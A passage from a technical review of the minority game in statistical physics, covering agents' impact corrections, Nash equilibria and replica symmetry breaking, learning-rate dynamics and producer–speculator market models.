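A game with two agents and one pattern shows how a tiny change in η can have a large effect. The predictability, H = (m_1 + m_2)², is zero along the line m_2 = −m_1. At one end of the line, the first agent always chooses +1 and the second always chooses −1, and at the other end they do the reverse. In the middle, each agent chooses +1 or −1 with equal probability. Although H is zero along the whole line, σ² is 2 in the middle and 0 at the ends.

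If η is slightly negative, H_η has a single minimum, in the middle. If η is slightly positive, H_η decreases from the middle towards both ends, so each end is a separate minimum. As η passes through zero, the resting state therefore jumps from the middle to one end, and σ² drops from 2 to 0. Without its constant term, H_η has a lowest value of 0 when η is negative and −2η when η is positive, so the lowest value changes continuously and only its slope jumps.

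The same happens in the five-agent example. Price takers with equal starting scores lose 3 points per round. With a small positive η, the group can instead settle into a state where agents 1, 2 and 4 always use their first strategies, agent 5 always uses its second, and agent 3 picks either of its two at random with equal probability. The average of A is still zero after both patterns, so H = 0 as before, but A is always +1 or −1 and the loss is 1 point per round. There are five other end states like this one, all with the same loss.

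In a large group below α_c, the states with H = 0 form a similar flat set, with many dimensions instead of one. Price takers stop wherever they first reach it. Any positive η tilts the set, so the group moves to one of its corners, where most agents use only one strategy. The corners are separate, and the starting scores and chance determine which one the group reaches. A small change in the starting scores can therefore lead to a very different end state, whereas for price takers it would shift the end state only slightly.

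Above α_c, H has a single lowest point, and the scores of unfrozen agents pull the group back towards it. The correction weakens every such pull in proportion to η, and De Martino and Marsili show that the weakest one vanishes when

η = (1 − √((1 − φ)/α))²

Here φ is again the share of frozen agents. For 64 patterns and 101 agents, the minimum shifts gradually until η ≈ 0.07. Above that value, several end states appear, but σ² still changes without a jump. At α_c, the weakest pull is already zero, so any positive η is enough to produce several end states.

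Heimel and De Martino derived the same boundary from the dynamics, after correcting an error in the earlier replica calculation. They also simulated pairs of identical groups of 450 agents that started with a slight difference between them. Below the boundary, both copies ended in the same state, and beyond it they ended in different ones. When the copies differed only after 500 steps, they still reached the same state, so the group is sensitive to its early history, but later disturbances fade.

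The end states are not always separate corners. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, analyzed the game without patterns for an odd number of players who judge their payoffs correctly. Under the replicator dynamic, at most one player is still mixing in the end. Because that player loses equally often on both sides, it can mix in any proportion. If one such player at a time switches sides, the group can move from any 51–50 split to any other without leaving equilibrium. The end states are therefore connected when η is exactly 1 and N is odd. When η is between 0 and 1, that player prefers to toss a fair coin, and the states are separate. The loss is 1 point per round in either case.

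### How much do agents need to know?

Agents may not have the information that the exact correction requires. Challet and colleagues acknowledged this and responded with the bonus for the strategy in use. Marsili and colleagues used the bonus rule in their simulations, so the sudden drop does not depend on agents knowing what their other strategies would have earned.

The bonus approximates the exact correction well when there are many patterns. Over one unit of rescaled time, it adds ηm_i to the gap between an agent's scores, while the exact correction adds 2ηk_i m_i. An agent with a bonus behaves as if its impact correction were η/(2k_i). With 64 patterns, most agents' strategies disagree on 28 to 36 of them, so their error is at most about 14%. With 8 patterns, the error is often larger. An agent corrects by a third too much if its strategies disagree on 3 patterns, and by a third too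 little if they disagree on 6. Below α_c these errors hardly matter, because any positive correction produces most of the benefit.

Agents can also correct too much for their own impact. Suppose that 100 agents in the game without patterns have η = 3, and 51 of them choose +1. Since A = 2 is smaller than η, the scores of those 51 keep moving in favor of +1, although any one of them could raise its payoff from −2 to 0 by switching. The group can get stuck at σ² = 4, a loss of 4 points, which is worse than an even split but far better than the 100 points that price takers lose.

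Allowing for impact is harder for an agent that learns only which side won, as in the 1997 game. The bonus rule uses A itself to score the strategies, and a bonus of 1 point matches an agent's impact only because payoffs are proportional to A. Under the one-point rule, the agent's own choice affects the result only when the others split evenly. If the others are 100 agents choosing at random, this happens in 8% of rounds, so the matching bonus is about 0.08 points. The matching bonus shrinks as the group grows and rises as the others coordinate better, but an agent that sees only the winning side cannot measure either effect directly. The agent could still guess a small bonus, and the theory for payoffs proportional to A suggests that a small one would be enough when α is low.

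### Negative corrections and mixed groups

An agent with a negative η penalizes whichever strategy it is using, which adds to the price taker's error. This pushes it towards using both strategies equally often. The extra term makes H_η a steeper bowl, so the group has a single end state at every α. Heimel and De Martino's theory agreed closely with their simulations for every negative η they tried, down to −1.

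With negative corrections, the unpredictable phase disappears. To remove all predictability, some agents must favor one strategy to offset the fixed imbalance Ω. A price taker can keep such a preference when H = 0, because its scores then have no tendency to change. An agent with a negative η loses the preference unless some predictability remains to support it. H therefore stays above zero, although it can be very small. With 8 patterns, 101 agents and η = −0.5, the theory gives an H of about 0.1 points.

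*On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* considers groups in which a share q of agents are price takers and the others have values of η drawn at random between −1 and 0. For any q above zero, there is a critical α below which H = 0, so even a few price takers bring the unpredictable phase back. If half the agents are price takers, the equations give a critical value of about 0.11 instead of 0.34. At the critical value, the agents with negative η use both strategies equally often, and the price takers alone offset the imbalance in every pattern.

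The result is different if a finite share of agents have a positive η. As α falls, several end states then appear to become possible before H reaches zero, so the group never enters the price takers' unpredictable phase.

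## The Nash equilibria of the game (2000–2001)

When slow learners fully allow for their own impact (η = 1), the group settles in a Nash equilibrium. The game has a vast number of equilibria, and the group's losses vary greatly between them.

### From coin tossing to an even split

The simplest case is a single round in which players choose +1 or −1 directly, with no patterns or tables. Kets and Voorneveld worked out every equilibrium of this game for any odd number of players. In one family of equilibria with 101 players, t players always choose +1, another t always choose −1, and the other 101 − 2t toss fair coins. The fixed choices cancel, so σ² = 101 − 2t. This gives 101 if nobody is fixed, 51 with 25 fixed players on each side, and 1 with 50 on each side. An equilibrium can therefore have any odd volatility from N down to 1.

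The numbers of fixed players on the two sides can also differ, as long as both are below 50. The players who mix then all favour the side with fewer fixed players, with the same probability. In a group of five, for example, one player can always choose −1 while the other four choose +1 two thirds of the time. For each of these four, the others' choices average −1 + 3 × 1/3 = 0, so neither side is better. Together the five players lose an average of 3.67 points per round.

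Learners do not settle in most of these states, because two agents who both mix can lower σ² by leaning towards opposite sides. σ² rises if two coin-tossers lean towards the same side, so coin tossing is a saddle point of σ². In their later review, De Martino and Marsili describe the other mixed equilibria of the full game as saddle points too, and learning never settles in them.

The remaining equilibria are *pure*, meaning that each agent always uses the same strategy. As one agent shifts between its two strategies, σ² changes linearly, so it is lowest when the agent uses only one of them. The only exception is when both strategies earn exactly the same, so that σ² is constant, but this almost never happens when there are many patterns.

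In the earlier example with five agents and two patterns, the agents can combine their strategies in 32 ways. Trying them all shows that 14 are equilibria, and in each of these the group loses 1 point per round. In the other 18, at least one agent would gain by switching strategy.

### How low the loss can go

Large groups with tables cannot always do so well. With two strategies per agent, Challet and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the loss in equilibrium:

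σ²/N ≥ (1 − 0.564/√α)² for α above 1/π ≈ 0.318

The 0.564 in the bound is 1/√π. At α = 1, the lower bound on the loss per agent is 0.436² ≈ 0.19, while price takers lose about 0.35 each. According to Marsili and colleagues, the probability of a loss below the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows.

The formula balances what an agent loses through its own impact against what it gains by choosing the better of its two strategies. Let x = σ/√N.

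1. After the other agents react, an agent's own impact costs it 1/(1 + χ), where χ is the susceptibility. When every agent is frozen, H/N = 1/(1 + χ)² and H = σ², so this cost equals x.
2. The gains of random strategies have a standard deviation of √(H/P), which equals x/√α.
3. The better of two draws from a bell curve is on average 0.564 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it earns 0.564x/√α.
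4. The average loss per agent is x², so x² = x − 0.564x/√α. Dividing by x gives x = 1 − 0.564/√α.

At α = 1, impact costs 0.436 and choosing the better strategy earns back 0.246.

With three strategies per agent, 0.564 becomes 0.846, and with four, 1.029, so at α = 1 the bound drops from 0.19 to 0.02 and then to zero. Extra strategies help these agents because each chooses its best one and stays with it, whereas price takers with many strategies lose more by switching among them. In simulations by Marsili and colleagues with 128 patterns, averaged over 100 sets of random strategies, the typical loss was close to the bound, especially when agents had few strategies.

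The bound comes from the simplest replica solution, which assumes that every pair of copies of the group is equally similar. That assumption is wrong for equilibria because there are so many of them.

### Counting the equilibria

Without tables, any split of 51 to 50 is an equilibrium. For 101 agents there are about 4 × 10²⁹ such splits, or 16% of all the ways the agents could choose.

With tables, the count depends on α. In *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*, De Martino and Marsili calculated the average number of pure equilibria over all random draws of two strategies per agent. They found that it grows exponentially with N. Their formula gives these values for 101 agents:

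| Patterns P | α | Factor by which each added agent multiplies the number, at the same α | Approximate number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 10²² |
| 34 | 0.337 | 1.37 | 10¹⁴ |
| 101 | 1 | 1.23 | 10⁹ |
| Far more than 101 | Very large | 1.13 | 10⁵ |

As α approaches zero, the factor approaches 2, so the number of equilibria grows like 2^N, the number of all combinations. With few patterns, agents need to balance the two sides only a few times. The share of combinations that achieve this shrinks as N grows, but much more slowly than the number of combinations increases.

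An average like this can mislead if a few unusual draws have enormous numbers of equilibria. De Martino and Marsili therefore went through every combination of strategies for groups of up to 20 agents, about a million combinations for the largest groups. The results agreed very well with the formula.

Equilibria are still rare among all combinations. At α = 1, only 10⁹ of the 2.5 × 10³⁰ combinations are equilibria, so a group that starts at a random combination is almost certainly not in equilibrium.

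### Replica symmetry breaking

When σ² has many separate minima, copies of the group can end up in different ones, so some pairs of copies can be more alike than others. Physicists call this *replica symmetry breaking*.

De Martino and Marsili showed that this happens at every α when η = 1. They tested it using the logarithm of the number of lowest states, divided by N. These states can be counted because every agent uses a single strategy. There is always at least one, so the logarithm cannot be negative. But at α = 1 the simplest solution gives −0.13, which for 101 agents would mean about one millionth of a state. The result is negative for every α above 1/π and minus infinity below it.

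When η is smaller, the simplest solution can still hold. It fails at the stability line, beyond which the group has several possible end states. Heimel and De Martino found that Q, the average of m_i², is 0.772 everywhere on this line. The share of frozen agents, φ, is therefore also constant along it, at about 66%, so for α above α_c the line is η = (1 − √(0.337/α))². It starts at η = 0 when α = α_c, reaches η = 0.18 at α = 1 and 0.42 at α = 2.74, and approaches η = 1 only as α goes to infinity.

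Heimel and De Martino corrected an error in the 2001 replica calculation, which had a 1 in place of 1 − φ. The error would have placed the start of the line at α = 1 instead of 0.337.

Beyond the line, De Martino and Marsili used the next simplest assumption, *one-step* replica symmetry breaking. It sorts the copies into families, with one degree of similarity inside a family and a lower one between families. The solution divides the diagram of α and η into three regions, in addition to the one where the simplest solution holds:

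| Region | Where | Agents' behavior | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single end state | η below the stability line | Some agents switch | Depends on η |
| Several end states, some switching | η just above the stability line | Some agents still switch | Depends on η |
| Many end states, no switching | Larger η, with α above 0.090 | Every agent uses one strategy | Positive and the same for all η |
| Almost no loss | α below 0.090, any η above 0 | Every agent uses one strategy | About zero |

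The simplest solution gives a rough estimate of the η above which agents stop switching strategies, η = 1 − 0.564/√α. At α = 1, agents reach a single end state if η is below 0.18, and each agent keeps to one strategy if η is above about 0.44. Raising η further, so that agents allow more fully for their own impact, no longer reduces the loss.

The one-step solution agrees very well with the losses in simulations, much better than the simplest solution does. The comparison is not exact, because the theory gives the lowest possible loss, while a simulated group ends in a typical equilibrium that may not be the best. De Martino and Marsili also expected the exact solution to need infinitely many steps. The first step moved the point where the loss vanishes from α = 0.318 to 0.090, and later steps could move it again.

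Even there, the loss cannot be exactly zero. For any one combination of strategies, the chance that σ²/N is below a small number ε is about (eε)^(P/2), where e ≈ 2.718. There are 2^N combinations, so a very large group is unlikely to have even one with a loss below 4^(−1/α)/e. At α = 0.09 this minimum is less than one ten-millionth of a point per agent, too small to matter in practice.

### When the record of winners repeats

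These results are for patterns that come up at random. If the pattern is the real record of past winners, a group in a pure equilibrium ends up repeating a short cycle of records, as described earlier. Suppose the record covers the last two winners, and the agents' fixed choices happen to make the side that lost one round win the next. If +1 has just won twice, −1 wins next, and from then on the two sides take turns. If −1 has just won twice, +1 wins next and the same alternation follows.

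The game soon alternates between the records "+1, −1" and "−1, +1", whatever the first record is. The other two records never return, so the agents' choices after them no longer matter.

With longer records, the cycle contains only about √P patterns. A group of 101 agents who remember ten rounds can see 1,024 different patterns, so α is about 10. If only about 32 of these recur, the effective α is 0.32. With random patterns, the loss per agent is at least 0.68 at α = 10, but the lower bound is almost zero at α = 0.32. When N grows at a fixed α, the effective α shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the loss per agent approaches zero at any α.

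An outside observer who knew the cycle could predict every winner but might not be able to profit. If the majority is larger than the minority by only one agent, a newcomer who joins the minority makes the two sides equal and earns nothing.

Price takers do not produce such cycles because many of them keep switching strategies. Their switching changes A by about as much as its average after each pattern, so either side can win and every pattern keeps coming up. This is why Cavagna could replace the real record with random patterns and see little difference. Marsili and colleagues conjectured that all patterns keep coming up as long as some agents keep switching, and expected cycles to appear once η is large enough for every agent to settle on one strategy.

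### Which equilibrium does a group reach?

The starting scores largely determine which equilibrium slow learners reach, but the learning rule matters too. In the game without tables, the replicator dynamic leaves at most one player mixing. Kets and Voorneveld compared it with three other learning models. In the first, players choose their best reply with some random error, and the resting states depend on the size of the error. With three players, as the error vanishes, these states approach either the equilibria with at most one mixer or the one where everyone tosses a coin. In the second, players choose any best reply to some belief that fits recent play, and the model gives no sharp prediction. The third adds the rule that players with several equally good replies repeat their latest choice. The group then reaches a pure equilibrium, provided that players remember at least two rounds.

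The last two models differ only in what players do when they are indifferent. In a 51–50 split, each of the 51 losers would still lose if they alone switched, so both choices are best replies. If several switch at once, the split becomes less even. A habit of repeating the last choice keeps them in place, much as a small bonus for the strategy in use does in the full game.

### Could agents find an equilibrium by reasoning?

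Marsili and colleagues doubted that agents could reach a Nash equilibrium by reasoning alone. They argued that the reasoning would be too complex for any realistic agent, and that in a large group no agent could safely assume that all the others were reasoning perfectly. Even perfect reasoners would have to agree on one of the many equilibria.

The calculation is easier than this suggests, at least for someone who knows all the tables. They could start from any combination of strategies and let agents switch one at a time, whenever a switch raises the agent's own payoff. After each pattern, a switch either changes A by 2 or leaves it the same, so the sum of A² over all patterns changes by a multiple of 4. A beneficial switch lowers the sum, so it must lower it by at least 4. If 101 agents pick their strategies at random and there are 34 patterns, the sum starts at about 101 × 34 = 3,434,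 so the process ends after fewer than 900 switches.

Finding the best equilibrium is much harder, because this process stops at the first one it reaches. The agents also do not know each other's tables, though slow learners don't need to, since each uses only its own scores and the aggregate.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that counting the equilibria of a general game is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a difficult combinatorial puzzle. They also showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties. Both results hold even for symmetric two-player games, but they allow arbitrary payoffs, so they do not show that the minority game is equally hard. For example, a short formula gives the number of pure equilibria in the minority game without tables.

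*Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games Using Distributed Computing Theory* (2021) studies a version in which players try to differ from most of their neighbors in a network, rather than from the whole group. Players repeatedly choose their best reply to their neighbors. If they all start with the same choice, the number of rounds they need to reach an equilibrium grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of players. If they start at random, it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of that logarithm. These lower bounds grow very slowly, so the result shows only that no fixed number of rounds is enough for networks of every size.

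## The speed of learning and the full dynamics (1999–2005)

Excess volatility in the minority game has two sources, price taking and overreaction. Most of the exact results above describe agents who learn slowly. Agents who respond sharply to small differences in score can lose far more, because they all respond to the same news.

### When agents overreact

Marsili and Challet isolated this effect in the game without patterns. Let D again be an agent's score for +1 minus its score for −1, divided by N. The agent's average choice is tanh(ΓD/2), where Γ is the learning rate. If all agents are price takers with equal starting scores, their values of D stay equal, so y = ΓD/2 describes the whole group.

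1. Each round changes D by −2A/N, so y changes by −ΓA/N.
2. In a large group, A/N is close to the average choice, tanh(y).
3. The next value of y is therefore y − Γ tanh(y).

Coin tossing, y = 0, is a fixed point of this map. Close to zero, tanh(y) is almost equal to y, so each round multiplies y by about 1 − Γ. When Γ is below 1, y shrinks steadily to zero. When Γ is between 1 and 2, y overshoots zero each round but still shrinks. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last.

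Suppose 100 agents start with an average A of 10. With Γ = 1.8, the swings shrink, and the next values are about −8, 6, −5 and 4. With Γ = 2.5, they grow, and the next values are about −15, 22, −31 and 43. The growth stops when each round changes the sign of y but not its size, which requires 2y = Γ tanh(y). For Γ = 2.5, this gives y ≈ 0.89 and tanh(y) ≈ 0.71. A then alternates between about +71 and −71, and σ² is about 5,000, compared with 100 for agents who choose at random.

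A learning rate of Γ = 2 is not extreme. In a game with 100 agents, an agent with this rate whose two scores differ by 100 points takes the better-scoring choice 88% of the time. Agents in the original game always take it, so their Γ is infinite and all 100 end up on the same side every round.

### The critical rate with patterns

With patterns and tables, Marsili and Challet compared the agents' scores at successive appearances of the same pattern. They treated each agent's probabilities as constant in between, disturbed the resting state slightly and asked whether the disturbance grew. Known results on random matrices gave them the fastest-growing disturbance, which stays under control only if Γ is below

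Γ_c = 4/[(1 − Q)(1 + √α)²]

where Q is the average of m_i², as in the exact solution.

As α falls to zero, Γ_c approaches 4. This is twice the value for the game without tables, because for any pattern half of the agents hold two strategies that agree, and only the other half can react. As α increases, Γ_c falls to about 2.5 near α = 0.15 and then rises to 7.03 at α_c, where most agents strongly favor one strategy.

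Above α_c there is no such limit, and A changes smoothly however fast the agents learn. This is because the group has only one resting state there, whereas below α_c it can jump back and forth between different states and still have A average zero after every pattern.

The formula gives only a rough estimate of where the smooth theory starts to fail, and in simulations the change was a gradual crossover. Marsili and Challet simulated 301 agents with 16 patterns who always used their top-scoring strategy. Between two appearances of a pattern, A changed by a sizable fraction of N, so the assumption of small, smooth changes no longer held. The calculation therefore gives no value for σ² beyond the point where the theory fails.

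### The thermal minority game

*A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market* (Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues, 1999) brought the learning rate into the theory through a variant of the game that started a dispute. It replaced the strategy tables with points on a sphere in D dimensions, where D corresponds to P. The public signal became a random direction, and an agent's bid became the projection of its strategy onto that direction, so bids could be of any size. This *thermal minority game* also introduced the softer choice rule that the exact solution uses, with temperature T = 1/Γ, so agents choose more randomly as T rises.

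With D/N = 0.1, agents who always used their best strategy did worse than coin-tossers. A moderate temperature brought σ below the coin-tossing level, and the benefit held over a more than hundredfold range of T. With D/N = 0.25, agents in the original game already did better than coin-tossers, and adding temperature improved their performance further. But at temperatures around 100, σ rose back to the coin-tossing value.

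Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Comment on: Thermal model for Adaptive Competition in a Market* (2000), disputed both the equations and the last result. They argued that one must measure time in units of D rounds, as in the exact solution of the ordinary game. Over that many rounds, random changes in the scores average out, and the same solution applies. In these equations, T only sets the speed of learning, so the return to coin tossing at high T was an artifact of simulations that ended too soon.

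Cavagna, Garrahan, Giardina and Sherrington conceded the last point in *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"* (2000). A group of N agents at temperature T needs about NT rounds to settle. With 100 agents and T = 100, that is 10,000 rounds, the length of a typical run in their study. When they waited about a million rounds, σ stayed low at high temperatures.

They rejected the rest, arguing that replacing each agent's random choice of strategy with its average amounts to letting agents play a blend of strategies they do not hold, and omits fluctuations that agents share. They also pointed out that the "exact solution" disagreed with simulations below the critical point. In *Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game*, Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington (2000) then derived equations that kept the randomness and showed that the outcome depends crucially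 on the starting scores.

### An equation with noise

Marsili and Challet reconciled the two positions in *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*. They followed a strategy's score over a short stretch of rescaled time that still contains many rounds, and split the change in score into an average part and a random part.

The size of the random part follows from a short calculation. With scores divided by P, one round changes a score by A/P in size, so the squared change averages σ²/P². The random parts of successive rounds are independent, and one unit of rescaled time contains P rounds. Their variances therefore add up to

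P × σ²/P² = σ²/P = σ²/(αN)

Since σ² grows in proportion to N, this noise does not vanish in a large group. Cavagna and colleagues were therefore right that the dynamics are random, but the minima of H still give the agents' average choices.

The noise makes the agents' score gaps fluctuate around their resting values. Above α_c, Marsili and Challet found that the gaps of the agents who still switch have the same kind of distribution as a physical system in contact with a heat source, at a temperature of

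Γσ²/(2αN)

Γ acts like a temperature for the group, although it acts like an inverse temperature for a single agent. An agent with a high personal temperature T chooses more randomly and has a small Γ, which makes the group colder. More random individual choices therefore steady the group, because no agent responds strongly to the latest change in the scores.

Above α_c, these gaps fluctuate independently, so σ² does not depend on the learning rate. This explains why fast learning is harmless there, which the stability calculation does not. Below α_c, the correlated fluctuations described earlier raise σ², and a larger σ² means more noise, so σ² must be solved for self-consistently.

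For slow learners, Marsili and Challet solved this condition approximately:

σ²/N ≈ ½(1 − Q)[1 + Γ(1 − Q + α(1 − 3Q))/(4α)]

At α = 0.11, where Q is 0.12, extremely slow learners lose 0.44 points each per round. At Γ = 0.1, the loss is about 0.53. (With scores divided by P, as here, a learning rate is α times its value in the formula for Γ_c, so the critical rate at this α is about 0.28.)

They solved the condition numerically for faster learners. The results agreed with direct simulations of the game at α = 0.1 with 160, 320 and 640 agents, including at learning rates far above the critical one. The equation therefore covers the turbulent regime, although only numerically.

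*Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games*, a 2002 review by A. C. C. Coolen of King's College London, qualifies this settlement. Both camps had used approximate expressions for the noise. Coolen calculated it without those approximations and found that it has two parts, one mainly from the random order of the patterns and one mainly from the agents' random choices. He also noted that the camps had been studying slightly different versions of the game, which helps explain why the argument lasted.

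### Why unequal starting scores help

Below α_c, slow learners that begin with a preference for one of their strategies waste less and are less prone to crowding cycles. Stronger preferences raise Q, and Γ_c grows as Q approaches 1. With extremely strong preferences, Γ_c grows in proportion to 1/α as α falls, so it becomes very large where crowding is otherwise worst.

Marsili and Challet tested this with 160 agents at α = 0.1 and several strengths of starting preference. When they plotted the loss against Γ/Γ_c, the curves nearly coincided at high learning rates. Far above Γ_c, the starting scores no longer mattered, because the score gaps fluctuated by much more than their initial size.

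Yang, Ting and Wong (2007), in *Effects of payoff functions and preference distributions in an adaptive population*, calculated how much variety is enough when agents always use their top-scoring strategy and there are few patterns. Suppose the starting gap between an agent's two scores follows a bell curve across agents, with a standard deviation of s points.

1. After a round with aggregate A, the gap shifts by 2A for the half of the agents whose strategies disagree on the current pattern.
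2. An agent switches only if its gap was close enough to zero. About NA/(s√(2π)) agents do so.
3. Each switch changes A by 2, so when the pattern returns, A has been multiplied by 1 − 2N/(s√(2π)).

The swings die out if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires s to exceed N/√(2π), or about 0.4N. With 101 agents, the spread must exceed about 40 points. A smaller spread leaves too many agents close to switching, and they overshoot as fast learners do.

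Below the threshold, the patterns do not necessarily become unstable together. In a game with two patterns, Yang and colleagues found that large swings first appeared after only one of them, and began to appear after the other when the spread fell to about 0.21N.

The threshold depends on payoffs being proportional to A. Under the original one-point rule, scores move by the same amount however small the majority is, so the agents keep overshooting. More variety then reduces σ² gradually but never stops the swings. If payoffs grow with the square of A, small swings die out while large ones persist, so the outcome depends on the starting state.

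### From many agents to one

The replica method describes only resting states, and it needs a quantity that the agents minimize. In *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game*, Heimel and Coolen used a method that needs no such quantity and follows the game from its first step. De Dominicis had developed the method for spin glasses.

First, they collected the probabilities of all possible histories of the group into one function, the *generating functional*. Its derivatives give any average one might want, such as how similar an agent's choices are at two different times. Next, they averaged this function over the random tables, which requires no copies of the group. Finally, they let N go to infinity. The many interacting agents then reduce to a single representative agent, whose score gap q changes according to

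q(t + 1) = q(t) − α Σ R(t, t′) s(t′) + √α ζ(t)

Here s(t′) is +1 or −1 for the strategy the agent used at step t′, and the sum runs over all steps up to t. The weight R(t, t′) measures how strongly that choice still affects the agent's own scores, both directly and through other agents' reactions. The random term ζ(t) represents the fluctuations of the aggregate, which are correlated across steps in a way that depends on how the representative agent behaves.

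The equation is therefore a condition on the agent's behavior. It uses two functions, one for how the agent's choices at different times are correlated and one for how they respond to an earlier perturbation. When these functions are put into the equation, the resulting behavior must give the same two functions.

For α above α_c, Heimel and Coolen solved this condition for the long run. They obtained the same critical value, 0.3374, and the same share of frozen agents as the replica method, and simulations of 4,000 agents gave matching results. This confirmed the replica results without using that method's least rigorous step. Coolen and Heimel later extended the method to the ordinary game, in which scores change every round. Above the critical point, the long-run state was the same as in the batch game and did not depend on the size of each score update.

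The volatility was harder to calculate because it depends on how choices are related over short intervals as well as in the long run. Heimel and Coolen could not calculate the short-interval part exactly, but they got a close approximation by leaving out the effect of past choices for agents who keep switching. In *Stationary states of a spherical Minority Game with ergodicity breaking*, Galla and Sherrington later constructed a variant whose volatility can be calculated exactly wherever the long-run state does not depend on the starting scores. The variant still has a phase in which the starting scores matter.

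The method also shows which kinds of randomness change the critical point. If agents add random errors to their scores before comparing them, α_c and the long-run state above it stay the same, because the gap between a frozen agent's scores eventually outgrows any error. If agents instead sometimes reverse their decision regardless of the gap, even frozen agents make mistakes, and Coolen's review shows that α_c becomes smaller.

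### Two outcomes at small α

Below α_c, the equation for the representative agent still holds but has more than one long-run solution. Heimel and Coolen calculated its first steps explicitly. If α is very small and starting scores are equal, the crowding cycle appears almost at once, with nearly all agents reversing their previous choice by the second update.

They then found two kinds of long-run state for α close to zero. In one, many agents alternate and σ²/N is proportional to 1/α. In the other, almost everyone is frozen and σ²/N is proportional to α. The alternating state exists only if the agents' starting preferences are weak enough. If every agent starts with the same size of gap between its strategies' scores, that gap must be below about 0.242N points, or 24 points for 101 agents. Differences in starting scores could explain why earlier researchers had reported both very high and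 very low losses at small α.

The evidence for the exact limit is weaker than for the two states. Heimel and Coolen derived it by assuming that the gaps follow a bell curve after the first few steps. Their simulations were compatible with it, but even 4,000 agents were too few to test values of α below 0.0125 reliably.

### Memory when agents allow for their own impact

Heimel and De Martino applied the method to agents with an impact correction η. To solve for the long-run state, they assumed that its statistics do not change with time, that a small push has a finite total effect, and that pushes from the beginning of the game eventually stop affecting the group. All three assumptions held for negative η. For price takers, the assumption of a finite total effect fails at α_c.

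For positive η, only the third fails at the stability line. A small early push can determine which agents freeze, and a frozen agent keeps its strategy, so the effect never fades. This explains why their paired groups ended in different states after an early difference but not after a late one, when the frozen agents' gaps had grown large.

Heimel and De Martino found no *aging* in the game, whereas spin glasses that can settle in many states usually do age, meaning that their response to a disturbance keeps changing with the time since they were prepared. They suggested that the game might not age because its rules, unlike those of ordinary physical systems, do not make each step as frequent as its reverse in the long run.

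Marsili and Challet expected the long-run state to depend again on the learning rate Γ whenever some agents correct for their impact and still switch strategies, because the gaps between their strategies' scores no longer fluctuate independently. With the full correction, every agent freezes on one strategy and this dependence disappears.

### What remained unsolved

The theory is least complete below α_c. Exact equations exist there for both the batch game and the ordinary game, but their general long-run solutions are unknown. Heimel and Coolen's formulas for small α still take the share of frozen agents from simulations. For fast learners, Marsili and Challet's equation gives σ² only numerically. The two games also behave differently there, so a solution for one would not apply to the other.

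For positive η, the dynamical theory gives the memory boundary, where dependence on early events begins, but does not describe the states beyond it. The replica method describes those states only approximately.

Even above α_c, it is hard to prove rigorously that the group settles. Ortisi (2007), in *Polynomial rate convergence to an invariant measure for the continuum time limit*, offered a proof for Marsili and Challet's equation with unequal starting scores, and an upper limit on the settling time that grows in proportion to N. The proof relies on a theorem that requires noise that can push the scores in all N directions. When there are fewer patterns than agents, the noise acts in at most P directions, so the proof does not cover α between α_c and 1.

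## Price impact in market versions of the game (1999–2013 and since)

The basic game is a poor model of a market because its players always lose overall, so traders who were free to leave would do so. Physicists therefore added participants who trade for reasons other than speculation, and let speculators choose not to trade. These models produce price movements much like those of real markets, but only while most speculators ignore their own impact.

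### Producers and speculators

In *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, Challet and colleagues divided the market into two groups. *Producers* need the market for their business, for example to exchange goods or to insure against price changes. Each producer has a single strategy and never adapts, so its trades depend predictably on the pattern. *Speculators* are the ordinary agents of the game, who try to profit from that predictability.

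A producer loses 1/(1 + χ) per round, the loss given earlier for agents who never adapt. In the simplest version, each speculator's two strategies are exact opposites. If there are ρ producers for every speculator, a speculator's average gain is

ρ/(1 + χ) − (ρ + Q)/(1 + χ)² − (1 − Q)

The first term is the money that producers lose, shared among the speculators. The second is the predictability H per speculator, and the third is the cost of switching strategies. For 64 patterns and 256 producers, a case that Challet and colleagues also simulated, the formulas give these gains per round:

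| Speculators | Gain per speculator | Gain per producer |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | +0.53 | −1.00 |
| 28 | +0.46 | −0.84 |
| 74 | +0.33 | −0.60 |
| 128 | +0.14 | −0.34 |
| 158 | +0.02 | −0.21 |
| 212 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

Each new speculator removes some of the predictability that the others exploit. This reduces the producers' losses, which reach zero at about 212 speculators, where H also reaches zero. By then the speculators are losing money. Challet and colleagues called the relationship a symbiosis, since speculators need producers to make a profit and producers lose less when speculators are present.

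Speculators can make an average profit only if there are more than about 1.87 producers per pattern. The threshold is this high partly because speculators are price takers, meaning they ignore their own effect on the price. A lone speculator that always used the better of its two strategies would break even at about 1.57 producers per pattern.

### The option not to trade

Real speculators would leave a market in which they kept losing. Challet and colleagues pointed out that these departures would raise α and make the market predictable again. They tried a rule in which an agent trades only if one of its strategies has a positive score. The market then stayed just on the predictable side of the critical point, and the producers' losses were very small. More speculators traded as the number of producers grew.

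In *Minority Games and stylized facts* (2001), Challet, Marsili and Zhang identified two faults in this rule. If there are no producers and many speculators, about 75% of the speculators keep trading although there is nothing to gain. The rule also guarantees a loss. For example, a speculator's score might rise from −2 to +3 while it is only watching, so it enters the market, then leaves when the score has fallen to −1. It gained nothing from the 5-point rise because it wasn't trading, and it lost 4 points once it was.

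Their remedy was to let a speculator trade only if its best strategy has gained more than a small amount ε per round on average. One can think of ε as the interest the money would earn in a bank, plus a margin for caution. The total gain required rises over time, so a speculator can now enter, make a profit and leave when its strategy falls behind.

Even a tiny benchmark ε makes a large difference. *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model*, by Challet and Marsili, solves a version in which each speculator has one strategy and decides only whether to use it. With one producer per pattern, the market becomes almost unpredictable at about 4.15 speculators per pattern. Beyond that point, most additional speculators stay out and the volatility levels off if ε is slightly positive, but they keep trading and the volatility rises if ε is slightly negative. The critical line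 is therefore at ε = 0, where the number of active speculators jumps.

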